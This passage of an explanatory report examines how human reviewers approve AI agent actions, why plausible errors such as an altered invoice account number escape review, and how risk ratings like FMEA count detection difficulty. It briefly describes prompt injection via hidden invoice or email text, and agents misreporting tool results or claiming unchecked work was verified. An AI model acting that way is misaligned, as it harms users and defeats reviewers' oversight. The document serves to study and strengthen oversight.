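# Errors That Look Correct and Human Approval of AI Agent Actions

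## What the reviewer approves and what makes an error look correct

AI agents are programs that operate other software to carry out tasks for a person, such as editing files, sending email and buying things. Because an agent can get a task wrong, many agents stop before certain actions and ask a person to allow or refuse them. This request is called an approval prompt, and the person who answers it is the reviewer. Someone who accepts an agent's finished work is also a reviewer, because they make the same judgment slightly later.

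Reviewers can stop only the errors they notice, and some wrong actions look so much like the intended one that a quick reading won't reveal the difference. Developers and companies often give actions a risk rating, a score or category that determines what checks an action gets before it runs. Should that rating depend on how hard the action's errors are to notice, as well as on how much harm they do? And do reviewers tend to approve the most harmful errors, which are the ones people most rely on them to stop?

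### Agents and when they ask

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI model that "directs its own processes and tool use". The agent plans, acts, observes the result, and adjusts, repeating this loop until it has finished or needs a person. Its tools are the services it can operate, such as a calendar or an expense system. Without access to an expense system, a model can read a receipt but cannot file it.

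Definitions of an agent differ. Instead of choosing one, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) set four requirements when they cataloged 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. An agent had to do most of its work without continuous input from the user. It had to pursue a broad goal through several steps, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls on its own. It also had to be able to change things through its tools and handle loosely worded instructions across a range of tasks. Approval matters because agents can change things. If a chatbot gets an account number wrong, a person still has to act on the mistake, but an agent with access to the bank can send the money itself.

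Products differ in when they pause for approval. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent was running. Some ask before every action. Others let the agent work freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment, and ask only when an action would reach outside it. Others ask when an action matches a list of dangerous patterns or when the software rates the risk as high. The reviewer can usually allow or refuse the action, and many products add an "always allow" button that approves later requests of the same kind in advance.

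Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists sending messages, submitting web forms and modifying the user's data among the browser agent's actions that call for confirmation. The agent may hand a financial transaction back to the user to finalize. According to the same page, the user is responsible for the agent's actions, including its mistakes.

Human approval is becoming less common as a default. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's programming agent, Claude Code, asked by default before it ran commands or modified files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, 2026, an automated check decides on each action in new sessions on individual and team subscriptions, unless the user has chosen otherwise. Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the check blocks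 three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so human reviewers probably make fewer but weightier decisions than before.

### An invoice, and what the prompt leaves out

In an invented example, a small firm asks an agent to pay the week's bills. The agent opens an email from Marlow Paper, a new supplier, reads the attached invoice, copies its details into the firm's payment file and prepares a bank transfer. It then asks the bookkeeper, "Pay $4,800 to Marlow Paper?"

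Prompts that short are fairly typical. Wang and colleagues found products that ask little more than whether to allow the action, and others that print the raw command. Some prompts also explain the risk, show a file before and after the change, or set out a whole plan, but in daily use people mostly see a single line of raw command. Even an exact command can leave unclear what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of user reports about agents and files, includes a routine-looking request to run a script called setup.py. A person who approves it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

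Now suppose that the payment is wrong. Here are three ways it could go wrong, each of which sends $4,800 to an account the firm did not mean to pay:

- **Unrelated account.** The prompt names the payee as D. Kessler, of whom the bookkeeper has never heard.
- **Near-identical account.** The payee reads "Marlow Paper" and the amount is right. The payment file holds the correct account number, but the transfer has two of its digits swapped.
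- **Altered invoice.** When the agent copied the invoice into the payment file, it changed the account number. The transfer now matches the file exactly, and only the supplier's original email shows the difference.

If the bank cannot recover the money, the firm loses $4,800 in every case and still owes Marlow Paper, but the bookkeeper's chance of preventing the loss differs greatly from case to case. The near-identical account and the altered invoice are plausible errors, meaning wrong actions that resemble the right one in the information the reviewer sees.

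*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) makes a distinction that helps describe another feature of the altered invoice. A local violation is evident from the proposed action and its details, while a cumulative violation is evident only when someone relates the action to earlier steps. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction in a vendor's note then leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable.

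The altered invoice is cumulative in the same way. The other two wrong payments are local, but that doesn't make them equally easy to catch. The swapped digits appear in the transfer, but someone has to compare them with the correct ones.

Much therefore depends on the display. Hossain and colleagues designed four versions of an approval prompt with increasing amounts of information or organization. Applied to the invoice, they would give the bookkeeper roughly this:

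| What the prompt contains | Unrelated account | Near-identical account | Altered invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | Plain from the payee's name | Hidden, since no account number appears | Hidden |
| The action's exact details as well | Plain | Visible on a digit-by-digit comparison with the payment file | Hidden, since the details match the payment file |
| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | Plain | Visible on comparison with the logged number | Visible to a bookkeeper who finds the copying step in the log |
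| The same facts, arranged around the action's combined effect | Plain | Visible, with the transfer linked to its source | Visible, with the altered number linked to the copying step |

The practitioner study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes with a related recommendation that tools should distinguish what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user meant it to do. In the invoice case, the agent had permission to edit the payment file and pay a supplier, but nobody meant it to change the supplier's account number.

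### Likelihood, severity and difficulty

The invoice example involves three separate properties of an action that are easily confused. The first is the chance that the action is wrong. The second is severity, or how much harm the action does if it is wrong, including whether anyone can undo it. The third is detection difficulty, or how likely a given reviewer, with given information and time, is to miss the error.

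A transfer with two swapped digits looks routine but costs $4,800, while a harmless command that deletes a folder of temporary files may look alarming. If the agent copies 999 out of 1,000 account numbers correctly, the bookkeeper still can't tell from that record what the remaining error will cost or whether anyone will spot it.

Anthropic graded Claude Code sessions on separate scales for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The harm scale ran from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and company-wide, irreversible harm, such as leaking all of a company's source code, scored 10. Neither scale measured how hard it would have been for a person to foresee the harm.

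Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people lose the ability to engage with a system that rarely needs them. If they are right, an agent's remaining errors become harder to catch as it becomes more reliable.

A miss is a wrong action that the reviewer approves, and a false alarm is a correct action that the reviewer refuses. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after review, and it depends on all three properties.

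An error that the reviewer misses is visible if something outside the reviewer's own judgment signals a failure, as when the wrong account number does not exist and the bank rejects the transfer. If the bank accepts the transfer, the error is silent. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this distinction on programmers. A silent error can still be implausible. The payment to D. Kessler triggers no alarm at the bank, but any bookkeeper who reads the name should stop it.

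### Why the same error is plain to one reviewer and hidden from another

How hard an error is to detect depends on the error, the reviewer and the display together. A colleague who had phoned Marlow Paper that morning and written down its account number could catch the altered invoice from the exact transfer details. The bookkeeper could not catch it from the same details, because the only thing to compare them with is the payment file.

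The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% of the mammograms correctly and very experienced readers 45.5%. Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced readers got more than half wrong. Checking the account number on the invoice doesn't take expert judgment the way reading a mammogram does, so access to the supplier's email may help the reviewer more than years in bookkeeping.

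People also disagree about what deserves suspicion. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that reviewers who labeled 125 agent actions as risky or not reached only moderate agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This figure measures agreement about risk, not detection of known errors, but it suggests that one reviewer will look closely at requests that another approves with little scrutiny. A single difficulty rating for "pay an invoice" would assume a particular reviewer and a particular screen.

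Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for themselves. *Automation*, Skitka's report on experiments for NASA, describes two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. The bookkeeper might rely on accounting software to flag suspicious payees, see no flag, and never look at the account number. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice without verifying it, or even despite contrary evidence. The agent reports that the details match, and the bookkeeper approves even though the payment file open on the desk shows a different number.

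The EU's AI Act requires, among other things, that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to "remain aware" of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). That awareness might prompt the bookkeeper to compare the numbers, but the bookkeeper still would not have the original email.

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as they answer many approval prompts. It is a separate weakness from automation bias, which can mislead someone on the first prompt of the day.

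### Where the resemblance comes from

A wrong action may resemble the right one by accident. Agents often get most of a task right and one detail wrong, such as two swapped digits in a transfer, and the correct details make the wrong one more believable. Google warns that its browser agent may click the wrong link, put the wrong quantity in a cart or report a task as done when it is not. Mitchell and colleagues describe how an agent may call a real tool with incorrect settings, or misreport what the tool returned, in ways that are plausible and hard to verify.

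Training can also make errors look correct. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and they often evaluate deployed agents by how users respond. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a tired reviewer may approve an explanation because it reads smoothly. If the developer treats that approval as evidence of success, training can unintentionally favor confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, whether or not the work is right. In the invoice case, an agent trained this way might guess at a blurred digit and report the number as checked. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a risk and do not measure it in a deployed agent.

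An attacker can also design an error to look correct. The usual method is prompt injection, which means planting text in material that an agent reads so that the agent serves the attacker's aims instead of the user's. Google notes that the user may be unable to see these instructions even though the agent can. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) lists malicious sites, third-party content embedded in a page and user reviews as places where they can appear. Anthropic gives the example of an email that tells an agent to forward the user's last ten messages to a stranger. A reviewer who saw that request would have good reason to refuse it. A hidden line in Marlow Paper's invoice that replaces one account number with another would be more likely to get past review, because the bookkeeper already expects to pay that invoice.

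The bookkeeper's screen could look identical in all these cases, but the source of the error matters for a risk rating. Accidents do not depend on what the bookkeeper checks, so a firm can use past payments to estimate how often they occur and how often someone catches them. An attacker who learns that the bookkeeper compares only names and amounts will change the account number, and can wait for a larger invoice.

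## How missed errors change expected harm

The firm's expected loss from wrong payments depends on how often the bookkeeper misses them. Let p be the chance that a payment is wrong, S the loss if a wrong payment goes ahead, and m the chance that the bookkeeper misses the error. Without review, the expected loss per payment is p × S. With review, the firm loses money only if the payment is wrong and the bookkeeper approves it, so the expected loss is p × m × S. Review therefore reduces the expected loss by p × (1 − m) × S.

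Suppose that 2% of an agent's payments are wrong and that each wrong payment loses $10,000. Without review, the expected loss is $200 per payment. A reviewer who misses one error in ten reduces it to $20, while a reviewer who misses nine in ten reduces it only to $180.

Review has costs too. Suppose each review takes $2 of the bookkeeper's time, and the bookkeeper wrongly refuses 5% of correct payments, with each refusal costing $20 in delay. Review then costs about $3 per payment, which is worth paying to prevent either $180 or $20 in expected harm. But if a wrong payment loses only $500, review prevents $9 per payment at the low miss rate and $1 at the high one, so at the high miss rate it costs more than it saves.

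Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, derive the same kind of product: the chance of a failure, times the chance that the failure leads to harm, times the severity of the harm. They prove that if a failed output causes harm whenever it is executed and only then, the second factor equals the chance that a failed output is executed. When a person's approval is the only barrier to execution, that factor is m.

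They apply the formula to Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. By their estimate, automatic halts and human approval of unusual orders would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million. The estimate assumes that these controls would have reduced the share of failures that got through from 90% to 15%. Nobody measured either figure, and the whole saving comes from the difference between them. If the faulty orders had looked normal to the person approving them, the saving would have been much smaller.

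### When the terms move together

S depends partly on what happens after approval, because people can sometimes undo a payment. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) discounts the magnitude of a harm by the chance that someone detects it in time and can repair it. Suppose a bank can return a $10,000 transfer in 80% of cases if the firm reports it within a day. If the firm notices half of its wrong transfers that quickly, S is $6,000. If the error is silent and the firm notices only 5% in time, S is $9,600. An error that fools the reviewer may also fool whoever reconciles the accounts, so a plausible error can raise both m and S.

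The error rate and the miss rate can also rise together. Suppose half of the firm's invoices are clean and half are blurred scans. The agent gets 1% of the clean ones wrong, and the bookkeeper misses 10% of those errors. The agent gets 3% of the scans wrong, and the bookkeeper misses 90% of those errors. Multiplying the average error rate (2%) by the average miss rate (50%) gives an estimate of 1% of payments going out wrong. The true figure is 1.4%, because the agent makes more errors on the scans and the bookkeeper misses a larger share of them.

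*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the general rule, which builds on Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 model of software faults. The chance that an error escapes is the product of the two average rates plus the covariance of the rates, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Ghanem focuses mainly on AI models that check code written by similar models, but the rule also applies to human reviewers. A person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view becomes more likely to share its mistakes.

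### Why a second prompt may not help

In the $10,000 example, the expected loss before review is $200 regardless of m, but review prevents less of that loss as m rises. A risk rating that accounts for detection difficulty will therefore rise as human review becomes less effective. If the firm responds to a high rating by showing an approval prompt, it is relying on the bookkeeper to catch the errors they are least able to catch.

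The firm should respond to a high rating of this kind with a different check. It could lower m by giving the reviewer new information, for example by phoning the supplier on a number from an earlier contract. Or it could lower S by holding payments to new accounts for a day, so there is time to cancel them.

Asking a person to check twice helps more if their misses are random than if they keep missing the same errors. *Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, 2024) tested whether people miss the same things a second time. Participants searched for a letter T among Ls on 300 displays, half of which contained a T, and saw each display twice. The chance of missing the same target both times is the product of the two miss rates if misses are random, and the smaller of the two rates if people consistently miss particular targets. With clear letters on a plain background, the misses were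 almost entirely random.

At a miss rate of 0.9, a second prompt would cut the residual risk from $180 to $162 if misses were random, but would leave it at $180 if they were consistent. Swapped digits are a little like the letter T, since they are in plain view and a second look might find them. A second look at the same screen would not expose the altered invoice.

The same arithmetic applies when the firm adds a different control. If the reviewer misses 10% of errors and a software check misses 20%, together they miss 2% if their misses are independent. If they tend to miss the same errors, they could together miss up to 10%. Srivastava (2026) proposes *R-BED*, a method for deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to deploy, and advises using the whole range unless tests have shown independence. A program that compares the transfer with the payment file will fail on the altered invoice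 for the same reason the bookkeeper does.

Ghanem's framework for software security shows how a rating could affect which checks an action gets. It considers verifiability, meaning whether a check independent of the acting model exists, separately from consequence and reversibility. An action with severe consequences normally needs a person's approval, if there is time for an informed review. If the action is also hard to verify, the machine may only give advice, and a person must decide and act. Ghanem proposes this rule but has not tested it.

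### Examining and noticing

A reviewer can miss an error by not examining the action properly, or by examining it and not noticing what is wrong. Let a be the chance that the reviewer properly examines a wrong action, and d the chance that they notice the error when they do. If reviewers approve whatever they don't examine, the chance of missing the error is m = 1 − a × d.

Suppose the bookkeeper examines half of the wrong payments and notices the error in a fifth of those. The miss rate is 0.9, which leaves $180 of the $200 loss. If a reminder persuades the bookkeeper to examine every payment, the miss rate falls only to 0.8 and $160 remains. If the firm instead changes the prompt so that examination always reveals the error, the miss rate falls to 0.5 and $100 remains, even though the bookkeeper still examines only half of the wrong payments. A firm that knew only the overall miss rate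 could easily choose the less effective remedy.

Radiology offers a precedent for separating the two. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of errors, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In the other 70% or so, the radiologist looked at or near it. In 25% of errors, that look lasted less than 600 milliseconds, which the researchers counted as a failure to recognize the nodule. In 45%, the radiologist looked for longer and still made the wrong decision.

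Those nodules were at least visible on the film. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether the relevant cues are available to a person from whether the person can detect them. If a prompt omits the account number, even a careful reviewer cannot detect a wrong one, so d is zero for that error. Reviewers can also spend effort on the wrong evidence. The programmers whom Dissanayake and colleagues studied ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the silent defect.

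Plausible errors can lower both terms. They give the reviewer little reason to start examining, and little to find on examination.

### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

So far the model treats noticing as a single probability, but reviewers can notice more errors by becoming more suspicious. A reviewer who refuses every payment misses no errors but is useless, because they also block every correct payment. Signal detection theory separately measures how well people distinguish errors from correct actions and how readily they object. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who look for errors in AI output.

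Every payment gives the bookkeeper some evidence that it is wrong, and an unknown payee gives much more than a familiar one. Wrong payments give more evidence on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap because a correct payment can go to an odd-looking account. Sensitivity is the difference between the two groups' average evidence, relative to their spread. The decision threshold, also called the criterion, is the amount of evidence at which the bookkeeper refuses the payment.

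Both can be calculated from two rates: H, the share of wrong actions that the reviewer refuses, and F, the share of correct actions that the reviewer refuses. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for people who check AI-assisted work:

- Sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)
- Threshold = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.3. A higher threshold means a reviewer who is more reluctant to refuse. Three invented reviewers show why both rates matter:

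| Reviewer | Wrong actions refused | Correct actions refused | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 50% | 10% | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Cleo | 50% | 0.5% | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Ben and Cleo both miss half of the errors. Cleo can tell wrong payments from right ones as well as Ana can, but she refuses a payment only when she is nearly certain it is wrong, so asking her to be more suspicious would help. Wrong and right payments look alike to Ben, so if he became more suspicious, he would catch more errors but also refuse many more good payments.

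As an example of this trade, Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organization whose staff have lost practice because an automated checker did most of the checking. The checker then fails. If the staff refuse 5% of correct work, they catch 21.5% of errors. If they refuse 20% of correct work, they catch 50.6% of errors without any gain in skill.

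Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common errors are and how much they cost. In 1,000 actions of which 20 are wrong, the more suspicious staff would catch about six more errors and refuse 147 more correct actions. If each missed error costs $10,000, the added suspicion saves money as long as each false alarm costs less than about $400. If each missed error costs $500, that limit falls to about $20.

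If correct decisions carry no extra reward, the best rule is to refuse when the evidence is at least (1 − p)/p × D/S times as likely to come from a wrong action as from a right one, where D is the cost of a false alarm. With an error rate p of 2%, a loss S of $500 and a false alarm cost of $20, this threshold is about 2. If the loss is $10,000, the threshold falls to about 0.1, so the bookkeeper should approve only if the screen is more than about ten times as likely to appear with a correct payment as with a wrong one.

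A plausible error makes that standard impossible to meet. If right and wrong payments look nearly the same on screen, the ratio stays close to 1 whatever the bookkeeper sees. When refusing a payment means a delay that costs $20 while someone phones the supplier, the firm should phone about every such payment, and inspecting the screen adds almost nothing.

Resemblance thus mainly affects sensitivity, while rarity seems to affect the threshold for reporting an error. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of visual search, found that people became more reluctant to report rare targets, with no reliable change in sensitivity. As agents improve and errors become rarer, reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of them. If the error rate falls from 2% to 1% but the miss rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3 as a result, the residual risk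 on a $10,000 payment rises from $20 to $30.

Fatigue is harder to assign to one term of the model. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews some 75 years of research on why people detect fewer targets the longer they keep watch. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter threshold, while Mackworth and Taylor attributed it to lower sensitivity, and researchers have disagreed since. Klein and Feltmate stress a further possibility, that people stop attending part of the time. In the model here, such lapses would lower a without changing the other terms.

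It is difficult to tell these explanations apart using detection rates. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that a stricter threshold should reduce false alarms, while lower sensitivity should increase them. In many experiments, though, false alarms are already too rare to fall further. Approval logs probably have the same problem. If a bookkeeper refuses fewer payments in the afternoon, the count alone doesn't show whether the bookkeeper has become reluctant to object, can no longer distinguish wrong payments from correct ones, or has stopped reading.

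### Three claims about dangerous errors

People who say that reviewers approve the most dangerous errors could mean at least three things:

- **Miss rate.** Reviewers miss severe errors more often than mild ones.
- **Average severity.** The errors that reviewers approve are worse on average than the ones they catch.
- **Share of harm.** Most of the total harm from errors comes through the ones that reviewers approve.

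In a hypothetical set of 100 wrong actions, 50 would each do 10 units of harm and the other 50 would each do 1 unit, for a total of 550 units and an average of 5.5 per action. The table shows the results for four pairs of miss rates.

| Severe errors missed | Mild errors missed | Average severity of approved errors | Average severity of caught errors | Share of harm through approved errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
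| 40% | 40% | 5.5 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 60% | 20% | 7.75 | 4.0 | 56% |
| 60% | 60% | 5.5 | 5.5 | 60% |
| 60% | 80% | 4.9 | 7.0 | 62% |

All three claims are false when both miss rates are 40%. All three are true when the rates are 60% and 20%, although reviewers still miss 40 errors out of 100. When reviewers miss 60% of all errors, most of the harm gets through even though they are no worse at catching severe errors than other errors. In the last row, they are better at catching severe errors, but most of the harm still gets through because they miss so many errors overall.

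The claims about miss rates and average severity always agree when there are only two levels of severity. With more levels they can disagree, because reviewers might miss moderately severe errors most often. Approved errors are more severe on average than caught ones whenever severity and the chance of a miss have positive covariance across errors. The claim about the share of harm depends instead on whether the miss rate exceeds one half when each error is weighted by its severity.

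Evidence for one claim is therefore not always evidence for the others. For example, a collection of disasters caused by actions that people approved cannot show that reviewers miss severe errors more often than mild ones. It leaves out the severe errors that reviewers caught, and few people write up mild errors. A researcher would need to know how many errors of each severity reviewers faced and how many they caught.

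More harmful errors may be either more or less likely to be missed. Attackers can choose errors that are both harmful and well hidden. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* describes a capable attacker who suppresses logs and tries to outpace the repair, so that timely detection becomes less likely as the damage grows. But people may also look harder when they know that a lot is at stake. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people searching for several targets at once can give some priority over others, and that reward reduced their tendency to miss rare ones. This can help only when the reviewer can see the stakes. A bookkeeper will probably read a $48,000 request more carefully than a $480 one, but a request to run a script may look the same whether the script deletes a scratch folder or a customer database.

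### Severity alone, or severity and detection

A firm could rate the risk of actions by severity alone, ignoring how hard errors are to detect. The main argument for this is that the ratings would be more stable. The loss from a misdirected $10,000 payment is roughly the same whoever reviews it, but the chance of missing the error varies with the reviewer, the screen and the time of day. A rating that includes detection difficulty might need revising whenever a designer rearranges the approval prompt.

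It could also tempt a firm to play down serious actions because somebody will check them. Srivastava's R-BED guards against this by separating inherent risk, the potential harm before counting controls, from residual risk. The classification of an action as high-consequence "is not lowered because a control exists". R-BED also produces no composite score, which is prudent because multiplying severity by miss rate can give very different errors the same score. A $10,000 error that reviewers miss 1% of the time and a $200 error that they miss half the time both score $100. If the reviewer is away for a day, the first error does fifty times as much harm as the second.

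However, severity ratings are less stable than assumed in this argument. *Oversight Has a Capacity* measured moderate agreement about risk among three reviewer personas played by a language model, not among people. The pragmatic persona labeled 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one labeled 45 safe. The difference may be weak evidence about human disagreement, but it shows how much a rating can depend on the rater's tolerance for risk. Severity also depends on how quickly someone notices the damage, so a severity rating partly reflects detection even when nobody scores detection separately.

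The argument for including detection is that two prompts can involve equally severe errors but leave different expected losses, such as $20 and $180. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) accordingly assesses the consequence of a wrong decision by the severity of the harm, its probability, and how detectable the error is before harm occurs. Engineers in other fields have long used ratings that include a similar detection factor.

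Detection does depend on the reviewer, but a firm can measure its own reviewers. Srivastava would treat human review as a safeguard only after a test with errors planted in the reviewer's ordinary work, at a realistic workload. The test has to count false alarms as well as catches, because *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* notes that scoring catches alone rewards reviewers for being suspicious.

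Such tests need many planted errors. By Srivastava's figures, a reviewer has to catch 29 out of 29 before the firm can conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%, and 299 out of 299 before it can conclude that the rate is below 1%. If the firm plants one error in every 50 prompts to match the real error rate, the smaller test takes 1,450 prompts and the larger one nearly 15,000.

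The planted errors must also resemble the agent's own. In the blurred-scan example, a test with errors planted evenly among clean and blurred invoices would give a miss rate of 50%, but the bookkeeper misses 70% of the agent's actual errors. Ghanem proposes measuring both rates and reporting their ratio, which here is 1.4. A ratio above 1 means that the agent tends to make the kinds of errors that the reviewer is more likely to miss.

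Rating severity and detection difficulty separately avoids most of the objections to combining them. Severity would determine how much assurance an action needs, and would stay the same if the reviewer or the screen changed. Detection difficulty would determine what kind of check can provide that assurance. A $10,000 payment to a new supplier would rate as serious under any reviewer, and the firm would phone the supplier because the bookkeeper cannot tell from the screen whether the account number is wrong.

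## Which risk ratings count difficulty of detection

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers use to anticipate failures in a product or process, includes a score for how hard each failure is to detect. A team lists the ways each step could fail and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection. A detection score of 10 means the failure will probably go unnoticed. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and usually deals with the highest numbers first.

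Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, applied FMEA to a hospital process in which an AI model analyzes a scan and physicians then decide on treatment. They chose the scores only as an illustration. Three possible causes of a wrong result from the model came out as follows:

| Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | Risk priority number |
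|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Unsuitable input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Model easily misled by small changes in the image | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

Unsuitable input tends to produce results that look wrong, so staff would probably notice. A fragile model can miss a tumor without leaving any sign. Multiplying occurrence by severity gives 10 for the unsuitable input and 24 for the fragile model. Once detection is included, the fragile model's number is eight times as high.

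A patient gets the wrong prescription only if the model is wrong and the physicians don't notice. Mercolli and colleagues would therefore lower the detection score if the clinic made sure that physicians caught the model's errors. Lowering it from 10 to 2 would cut the fragile model's risk number from 240 to 48 without any change to the model. Given the mammogram experiment described earlier, a clinic should measure how often its physicians catch such errors before it lowers the score.

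### Objections to the risk priority number

The risk priority number resembles the expected-harm formula in the previous section, but it multiplies ranks instead of measured quantities. On the scale that Mercolli and colleagues use, a detection score of 1 means that fewer than one failure in 10,000 goes unnoticed, and a score of 10 means that more than one in five does. The score rises tenfold while the probability rises more than 2,000-fold, so a risk priority number of 240 does not represent eight times the risk of a risk priority number of 30.

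That scale also reaches its maximum too early for approval prompts. Errors that reviewers miss 25% of the time and errors they miss 90% of the time would both score 10. In the earlier example of $10,000 payments, the first kind would leave $50 of expected harm per payment and the second $180.

Very different risks can also get the same number. Levinson (2020), in *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual Is a Major Advance*, a Quality Digest article, compared two manufacturing failures that each scored 240. Both had an occurrence score of 8. The first had a severity of 10 and a detection score of 3, so inspectors would catch almost all the defective items, but one that escaped could kill a customer. The second had a severity of 3 and a detection score of 10, so inspectors would catch few of the defects before shipping, but at worst they would annoy someone. Older practice partly dealt with this by requiring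 attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its total.

The scores are often guesses. Mercolli and colleagues acknowledge that reliable data are often missing and that scores can vary a lot between raters. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored each failure separately, and the team then discussed any differences until it agreed. The team did not formally record those differences, so readers cannot tell how far apart the first scores were. It examined a failure further if the product of its scores was at least 100. With a severity of 8 and an occurrence of 4, a detection score of 3 gives a product of 96 and a detection score of 4 gives 128, so a one-point difference in the detection score could decide whether the team examined a failure further.

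Difficulty of detection is probably hardest to guess for plausible errors. A team scoring "the agent changed the account number" already knows what the error is, so it may underestimate how hard the error is to notice for a bookkeeper who has no reason to suspect it.

### Action priority

In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a North American trade body, and VDA, the German automakers' association, published a joint FMEA handbook. The handbook replaced the risk priority number with an "action priority" and revised the tables for all three scores, according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023). Teams still score severity, occurrence and detection, but instead of multiplying the scores, they look up the combination in a table to get a priority of high, medium or low. If the priority is high, the team must improve its controls or justify leaving them as they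 are.

For failures with a severity of 9 or 10, the handbook's table works like this:

| Occurrence score | Detection 7–10 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | High | High | High | Medium |
| 2–3 | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Severity affects the result most, followed by occurrence and then detection. Levinson's two failures no longer tie, because the potentially fatal one gets a high priority and the annoying one a medium priority. Using the table also avoids treating ranks as quantities.

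The detection scores are still guesses. In the row for severe but rare failures, those with an occurrence score of 2 or 3, the detection score alone determines whether the priority is high, medium or low. Many of the agent errors that worry people most belong in that row. A firm that assumes its reviewers will catch these errors may give them a low priority.

SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another FMEA standard, introduced action priority too. The radiotherapy team described above still multiplied its scores.

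### Ratings in defense, cars and auditing

Other fields rate risk without a detection score. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A rater using this definition can still account for detection when estimating probability, since an error that people usually miss is more likely to cause harm. But the rater has to remember to do this, and readers can't tell from the final rating whether they did.

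MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, rates each hazard by combining one of four severity categories, from negligible to catastrophic, with a probability level. Two hazards with the same severity and probability get the same rating even if one gives plenty of warning and the other gives none. For software, the standard replaces probability with the degree of control the software has. Software that can cause an accident before anyone could detect the problem and intervene gets the strictest treatment. This accounts for whether a person has the opportunity to intervene, but not for whether they would recognize the need to.

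ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, comes closer. Engineers rate a malfunction by severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous) and controllability (how likely the driver or others involved are to avoid the harm). A malfunction is "simply controllable" if at least 99% of drivers could avoid harm, "normally controllable" if at least 90% could, and "difficult to control" if fewer than 90% could. At the highest severity and exposure, a simply controllable malfunction requires safety level B, and one that is difficult to control requires level D, the strictest.

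Controllability, like detection difficulty, depends on ordinary people's abilities. But a driver usually feels the car pull to one side, while the bookkeeper gets no such signal from the altered invoice. The thresholds are also set for tasks at which people usually succeed, so a reviewer who misses 15% of errors would be in the same worst class as one who misses 90%.

Auditors treat detection as something they can choose. In their standard model, audit risk is the chance of approving accounts that contain a serious misstatement:

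Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

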